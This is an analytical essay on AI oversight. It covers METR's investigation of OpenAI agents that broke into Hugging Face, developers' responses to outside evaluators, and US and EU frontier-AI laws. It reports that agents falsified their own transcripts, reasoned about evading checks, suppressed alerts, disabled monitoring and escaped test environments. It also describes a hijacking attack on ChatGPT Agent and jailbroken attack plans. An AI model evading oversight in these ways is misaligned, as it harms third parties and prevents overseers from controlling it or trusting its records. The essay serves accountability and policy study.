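Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations into the root causes of serious AI incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The table compares its proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what happened.

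| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Just over 90 percent of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for similar behavior | Outside the scope |
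| Assess whether planned fixes address the causes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR had also said that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts more quickly. The work at OpenAI fits that description, and METR called its answers preliminary. This was not the root-cause investigation METR had called for, because the investigators could not test what in the model's training had led to the attack.

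Critics objected most to OpenAI's control over the investigation's limits. In a comment reported by Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Fortune also asked why OpenAI had withheld the main model from the investigators and failed to preserve about 10 percent of the logs. METR's report partly answers both questions. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own staff too, and METR attributed the gaps in the transcripts partly to technical resets. But OpenAI could have made an exception to let outsiders test the model under supervision.

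In comments reported by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. OpenAI would then no longer decide the scope of the investigation.

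The main reply to the critics is that without such a body, readers would probably have had only OpenAI's report. They would have had a less accurate account of the agents' motives and might not have learned that the agents had falsified transcripts. METR also argued that bringing in independent researchers while the company was still investigating was valuable. To its credit, OpenAI supplied more records when the investigators showed that the first sets were incomplete, and its own calculation helped establish how much was missing. However, it never extended the dates or broadened the seven questions.

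The case shows that outsiders can correct a developer's account within weeks, even under restrictive terms, but not how other developers would have behaved or how much more an agency with legal powers would have found. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A developer whose agents cause damage only inside its own systems would face much less pressure to call in outsiders.

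## What companies do when an outside evaluator finds a problem

OpenAI could not easily ignore the outside findings on the Hugging Face break-in, because the attack was already public. Most findings about AI models attract far less attention. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public responses to nearly three and a half years of evaluation reports. For 86 percent of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported, they found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company.

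### From 449 reports to 154 findings without a documented response

The researchers started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings, an average of 2.5 per report, and then narrowed the list.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
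| All findings | 1,120 | | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | 85% | Adverse findings that met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | 86% | Significant risks without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented response |

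A finding had to concern an identifiable model or developer, because otherwise no particular company could be expected to respond. Judging hazards by the developers' own frameworks makes the results harder for companies to dismiss, since the industry says it takes these dangers seriously. But most frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the count may leave out many findings on subjects such as bias.

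A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant risks had such a response.

More than 900 of the original findings were not adverse under the study's definition, and many of those may have needed no response. The 86 percent figure therefore does not mean that companies ignored 86 percent of evaluations.

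The researchers also found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action. This doesn't show that governments respond more often than companies, because the two rates cover different sets of findings and a policymaker's response counted even if it fixed nothing.

### Problems that companies fixed

One of the clearest documented fixes was to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The American government institute CAISI tested it in July 2025 and found two new security flaws. CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent was using, according to LLMBase. OpenAI wrote that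 it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, and it credited CAISI with finding them.

OpenAI published its account of this work in September, so anyone who looked for a public response in August could have concluded that the company had done nothing, although the flaws were already gone.

Before ChatGPT Agent launched, sixteen other outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past its safeguards, and 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI used the findings to write and deploy fixes before launch. The UK AI Security Institute had also been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards every week since May, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Such frequent testing lets evaluators check whether the last fix worked.

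Security companies have had quick results too. In June 2026, Zenity reported a flaw that let an attacker set up a hidden agent with access to accounts the victim had already connected. The agent followed instructions in the attacker's emails and sent back the results. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw four days after Zenity disclosed it, according to SecurityWeek. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) describes two more flaws that OpenAI fixed after outside researchers disclosed them. One exposed credentials for the code-hosting service GitHub, and the other could silently leak users' data.

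These examples all come from one company and don't show how often such reports succeed. Some may fall outside the study, which drew on reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The company may have responded quickly because, in each case, the evaluators could demonstrate a particular attack and engineers could block it without withdrawing a product or abandoning a planned release. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is harder to act on, because the remedy may be to retrain the model, restrict who can use it, or keep it off the market.

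### Problems without a documented fix

On the day the Belfer study appeared, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for the US Congress, released the results of covert tests of the AI platforms ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that after its investigators got around the safeguards, each platform produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid.

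Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Such a general promise would not meet the study's definition of a response, although the companies may have changed their safeguards without announcing it. GAO labeled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers could not match a plan to a company. This may have kept attackers from learning which platform suited them best, but it also meant no company had to explain a particular failure.

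OpenAI published SecureBio's finding about Astra's protein designs without explaining what it did in response. Its safeguards on Astra's biological abilities may well have reduced the danger, but OpenAI did not link them to the finding, so a reader can't tell whether the finding changed anything.

In other cases, the evaluator and the company disagree about what happened, as METR and OpenAI did over whether agents had managed to falsify their records during the Hugging Face break-in. Until someone explains the discrepancy, outsiders can't judge whether anything still needs fixing.

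### How many fixes the study could have missed

A company can fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may have good reasons for either. Describing the fix could help attackers find similar flaws, and admitting the flaw existed could help someone sue. Crediting the evaluator would also be misleading if engineers were already working on the problem when the evaluator reported it.

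If companies had quietly made adequate fixes for 65 of the 154 remaining findings, they would have dealt with 90 of the 179 significant risks, or just over half. The study therefore can't rule out that companies act on most of the serious findings, but it does show that the public can seldom confirm that they have. Casper and colleagues conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify.

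Timing could also make companies look less responsive than they are. Before the study came out, a company had more than three years to respond to a finding from early 2023, but only about three months to respond publicly to one from August 2026. And if a company fixes a problem before the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator then leaves the problem out of its report, the study doesn't count the fix as a prompt response because there is no adverse finding to record.

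Missing reports can also make companies look better than they are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing adverse findings. The public may then learn only that a review took place. The most damaging findings could be the most likely to go unpublished, and companies may have less reason to fix a problem that nobody outside knows about. The number of unpublished findings is unknown, so the true response rate could be higher or lower than 14 percent.

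Some companies may never have received the findings, since even a published paper might not reach anyone who could act on it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explain that researchers lack both legal protection and a common system for reporting flaws in AI models. Many therefore keep a flaw to themselves or tell only one developer, even if other companies' models have the same flaw. Stanford HAI adds that AI companies sometimes suspend researchers who report flaws.

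An evaluator that works with the developer can report problems to it more directly. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, and describes 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If companies respond less often to evaluations they had no part in, the cause could be poor communication as well as indifference.

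A company can also be right not to act. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities was about twice what it should have been, and a company that had changed its model in response might have solved the wrong problem. The study's criteria were meant to remove minor findings, but deciding whether a risk is significant and a response proportionate still takes judgment. Casper also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for more rigorous outside assessment. That is a reason for other researchers to classify the same findings independently, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

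### Testing the product again

Researchers can check for unannounced fixes by repeating the original test. In an early example, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested commercial software that classifies faces a year after an audit called *Gender Shades*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company that the audit had not named had not.

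This suggests that public criticism can change a company's behavior, although the companies may also have differed in other ways. It also casts doubt on the value of anonymous results like GAO's. Measuring the product has an advantage over searching for statements about it, because a company that had fixed its software and said nothing would still have passed the second test.

Frontier models are harder to retest. Developers replace them within months, and a second test would show whether the next model still had the problem, but not why it had gone, since better training in general could have removed it. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to retest for problems found in unreleased models. Even so, repeating a sample of the tests behind the 154 findings would give much better evidence of what companies did than searching their announcements.

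Anthropic presents its work with embedded evaluators as a way to be publicly accountable for decisions it can't fully explain in public. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company had fixed a flaw without describing the fix. The study's definition would still exclude such a case, because it requires the company itself to document the response.

### From a finding to a decision

An outside evaluator's finding usually has no automatic consequence because the developer's staff decide what it means and treat it as one input to the company's decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessments can "complement and support" the developer's own. OpenAI likewise describes them as additional evidence for claims about abilities and safeguards.

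Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Before the finding leads to a remedy, people at the company have to make several decisions:

- **Whether the result is sound.** The company's researchers may argue that the test was unrealistic or that the graders were too generous.
- **Whether it crosses a threshold.** If the threshold is "meaningful help", they may accept the result and still decide that the help was not meaningful enough.
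- **What to do about it.** They could retrain the model, add a filter, limit access, delay the release or accept the risk.
- **Whether the remedy worked.** The same company usually decides whether anyone outside may test the model again.
- **What to tell the public.** The company can describe the finding and the remedy, mention only one of them, or stay silent.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the process can end there, and the public may not know. The people who decide also have an interest in releasing the model, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers.

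Companies can also rewrite the policy meant to guide these decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to make periodic updates among the features these policies share. A commitment may therefore no longer exist by the time a finding would trigger it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticized Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. There is no evidence that Anthropic made this change to escape a particular outside finding.

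Companies sometimes voluntarily make sacrifices for safety. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after AI agents misbehaved in 2026. They were responding to incidents, which are harder to dispute than test results. Harm that has already happened shows that the danger is real, but evaluations are supposed to prompt action before harm occurs.

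Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make standardized safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. If Cotra is right, a duty to respond would work much better for security flaws than for fears about loss of control, where a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree, given the same evidence, about whether there was a problem.

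### What regulators in other industries can do

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American regulators provide an example of each.

| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Outside evaluators of AI |
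|---|---|---|
| Access | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants | Before release, they need the developer's permission |
| Response | The Secretary of Transportation must reply to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days | They can ask for a reply but not require one |
| Remediation | The Federal Aviation Administration can forbid flights by an aircraft until its operator makes a required repair | They can recommend a fix |
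| Verification | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a drug factory again to check that it has corrected a violation | They can test a public product again, but need permission for an internal model |
| Follow-up | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can publish criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm does not address them within a year | They can publish a later report if their contract allows it |

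Food recalls show how these powers work together. If the FDA finds that a food is likely to cause serious illness, it can give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily, then order a recall if the company refuses. This differs from a voluntary fix by an AI developer because the food company knows that refusing can lead to an ordered recall.

The comparison is not entirely fair to AI evaluators, because METR and SecureBio are private organizations, and a private laboratory that finds bacteria in lettuce can't order a recall either. The larger difference is that the laboratory can report the bacteria to the FDA, which can order a recall, while AI evaluators often have no public authority that they can expect to act on their findings. New laws penalize developers for breaching some of their duties, but the study includes only one binding action, which suggests that governments had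 rarely used an outside evaluation as grounds for an order.

The Safety Board's arrangement may be the easiest to copy. The board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must still say whether the department will adopt each recommendation addressed to the department, and give reasons for refusing. Under a similar duty, AI developers could reject a mistaken finding but would have to put their reasons on record. This would also make many of the study's 154 cases much easier to interpret, because readers would know whether the company had fixed the problem, disputed it or accepted the risk.

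Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company document its corrective actions and its reasons for them, and send both to the outside verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system to check whether the correction worked in actual use and whether it had caused related faults. This process would also cover fixes that a company can't safely describe in public, because the verifier and the oversight body would see the full record.

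A regulator's formal powers do not guarantee that companies fix problems. Casper and colleagues compared how industries organize oversight, not how often companies fix problems, so their study doesn't show that food or drug companies would score better than 14 percent. Gujarat's pollution regulator could close a factory, but that power was of little use when audit reports falsely showed compliance. An AI regulator with the power to order a fix would have the same problem if developers could still choose a lenient evaluator or keep an adverse finding out of the evaluator's report.

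## What laws and government agreements require

In 2026, some disclosures that AI developers used to make voluntarily became legally required. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models on its market. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements.

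### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows the California law.

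The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call its annual audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

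| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ operations |
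| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Public disclosure | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed |
| Confidential disclosure to government | Risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Unredacted framework, model report, serious incidents |
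| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | External evaluation before release, with two exceptions |
| Test of independence | None | None | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results | Evaluators must be "independent"; listed qualifications cover skill, security and confidentiality |
| Models used only internally | Covered, mainly through confidential summaries | Same | Same, and the audit covers these duties | Covered, mainly by lighter tests |
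| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the company is based.

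The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to keep the threshold up to date. California's officials must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

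The fines differ even more. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could fine a provider 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

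### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, with no general exception for previews. A company that released a large enough model weeks before its model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now probably break California law. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, but that exclusion would hardly cover Google's offer to college students across the United States.

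A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet the last requirement by saying so. Developers need not disclose their prompts, the number of attempts, or the score that would have changed their decision. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which gave scores but did not explain how they led to the company's conclusion, might have met this standard.

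Developers with lower revenue have lighter duties. A startup could use investors' money to train a model above the computing threshold before it had many customers. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it would not have to publish its risk assessments.

The three states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

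- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A person who follows a chatbot's plan for an ordinary bombing does not seem to fit any of these. GAO obtained such plans from AI platforms in its covert tests, but developers could apparently leave this risk out of the risk summaries that the state laws require.

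### Enforcing a framework that the developer wrote

All three states require large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so an attorney general can enforce a company's promises. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the response to incidents, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The laws don't set the level of risk at which a company must stop.

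If a developer's framework requires two outside tests before release and the developer releases a model after only one, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the release would comply if the developer first changed the framework to require only one test. The developer must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the public might not learn about it until after the release.

Vague promises, such as the "may consider" clauses that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks, are even safer for the developer, so the legal duty could give developers a reason to replace firm commitments with weaker ones. But a developer can't secretly abandon a published commitment without risking a penalty. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

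The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether changes to a model require a new report. This gives companies some discretion over versions such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without a separate system card. A company that treats such a version as the same model with more computing power may not have to report on it separately.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An outside evaluator with rights like Apollo's can also explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, but the state laws don't give evaluators that right.

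New York can expand its disclosure rules without passing another law. A new office in its financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires privately held developers to tell that office who owns 5 percent or more of the company. This information could help officials notice when a donor to an evaluator also has a large stake in the developer, although the law does not expressly require the office to publish the names.

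### Models used only inside the company

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use, because it has not deployed the model. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office must agree to it. The summaries are confidential, and all three laws exempt them from public records requests.

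Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model long before its release, which partly addresses the problem of system cards appearing only at launch. But a developer only has to summarize "any assessment", so if it has assessed little, it will have little to send. The best protection against this is the requirement that a company's framework describe how it assesses and manages such risks, and that the company follow that framework.

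Incident reports also cover internal models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this definition could be to apply. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing indicates $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category seems relevant. METR found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts and that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks. One reason to count this behavior as an incident is that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that getting around controls is part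 of hacking, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't use a public records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the episode, because California exempts incident reports from such requests.

An adverse finding by an outside evaluator does not in itself count as an incident. If SecureBio showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, no state law would require the developer to report the finding within a fixed time or respond to it. The developer might later have to include the finding in a summary of its risk assessments.

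Employees may be the first to notice that a summary is incomplete. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. Neither state's provisions protect an employee who reports only to an outside evaluator such as METR, though other whistleblower laws might. The rewritten New York act has no whistleblower section.

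### The annual audit in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with SB 315's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The auditor does not have to repeat the company's tests of a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so an audit could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework.

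The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The law prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", which could affect which auditors a developer may hire. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could. It is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, which helps customers adopt Claude. That business would count as a financial interest under a strict reading, but not under one limited to shares and loans. The law also does not require developers to change auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

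Auditors must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. The law does not list examples, but a recent job with the developer or talks about a future one could count. Developers would find it hard to justify redacting these disclosures, since naming an auditor's former employer would rarely reveal a trade secret or threaten public safety.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Most outside evaluators have weaker access rights under voluntary contracts. The developer can still make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to support a disputed conclusion.

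The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, the developer's reasons for them, its internal controls, and the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It also sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the law lets the developer keep its redactions in place. If officials obtained the full text another way, such as through a lawsuit, the law would exempt it from public records requests.

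An audit that finds a developer departed from its framework does not automatically lead to a penalty or an order to fix anything. The auditor must recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. The attorney general can use the report as a lead and sue the developer for breaking its framework. No one else can bring such a case, so the report could have no consequences if the attorney general chooses not to act.

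Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so the first audits may differ widely in depth.

### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The EU Code comes closer to requiring independent tests of the model itself. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, qualified independent evaluators must test it as well as the company's own staff, with two exceptions.

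A developer does not need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other change that materially increases the risk. The new model must also score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. Since new flagship models usually score higher than their predecessors, this exception should mostly apply to smaller or cheaper models.

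The developer makes the comparison itself, however, and can disregard minor gains in ability if they don't materially increase the risk. A reference model that was on the market before the Code was published need not have gone through the Code's full assessment. A weak assessment of the old model could then excuse the new one from outside testing. If a reference model turns out to be unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it had skipped.

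The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A search could fail simply because so few organizations can do this work, or because the developer offered terms that no good evaluator would accept, though the Code requires adequate access, information and time.

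Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any confidential information they need. These qualifications do not cover ownership, fees or former jobs, so any limit on such ties must come from the separate requirement that evaluators be independent.

The Code also requires signatories, after releasing a model, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbor that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed, but they apply to evaluators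 the developer has selected and to models already on the market. They would not override a contract that bans publication about a model used only internally.

The Code covers models during development and internal use. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must run lighter tests at suitable points. But it does not have to complete the full assessment, including the external evaluation, until it is ready to put the model on the market. The Code therefore does not require an external evaluation of a model that a company uses only internally, even if that model is more dangerous than the ones it sells.

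Companies must give the regulator more information than they give the public. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives the unredacted framework and a report justifying each release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries when these are needed to reduce risks, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the summaries a significant improvement on existing practice, but says full publication with dangerous details removed would have been better.

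### The White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine the cybersecurity risks of developers' new models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a notable turn for an administration that had generally left AI developers alone. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the government might have access to a model for up to 30 days and would also develop classified tests.

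The public can't judge these reviews by their criteria because the White House has not released them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it did not plan to release the framework it had discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Some secrecy makes sense for tests that involve classified information, but a framework could explain who reviews a model and what happens after a bad result without revealing the tests.

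Six companies signed a broader White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines in early December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
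| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the board meeting is only an aim. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit took years or covered little. The published list does not define independence, set the scope of the audit, or require anyone to publish the results.

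It is also unclear which existing arrangements would count. Anthropic already pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and OpenAI has four embedded assessors. Their work might not meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit. METR accepts no payment from developers, so they could not hire it in the usual sense.

The accord nevertheless covers companies that have shown less interest in outside evaluation than Anthropic and OpenAI, and its deadline comes at least a year before the first Illinois audit. Because the companies' promises are public and dated, outsiders can also check whether each company has named an auditor, which is a small gain in accountability.

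### California's lawsuit and the European inquiries

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly, and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The article does not mention SB 53, though a claim of unlawful business practices can rest on the breach of another law.

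OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in and its staff's decision to let the tests continue after the June alert. Bonta has not yet proved that OpenAI's decisions were unlawful or that it deceived anyone, and no court has yet ruled on either question.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had voluntarily disclosed only 27 to the public. The gap does not by itself prove concealment, because the two figures might be based on different definitions of an incident.

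OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Companies may conclude that openness gives prosecutors evidence against them. That would support Wan and colleagues' suggestion that the risk of lawsuits discourages developers from publishing risk results. But a company that stayed silent could look worse if investigators later found the same facts.

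The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. The court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money, because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for fines.

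New York's law is not yet in force, and the main Illinois duties do not take effect for more than a year, so neither state has been able to show how strictly it will enforce these rules.

Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The reported plan does not establish that either company broke the law, and the Commission could still decide not to proceed.

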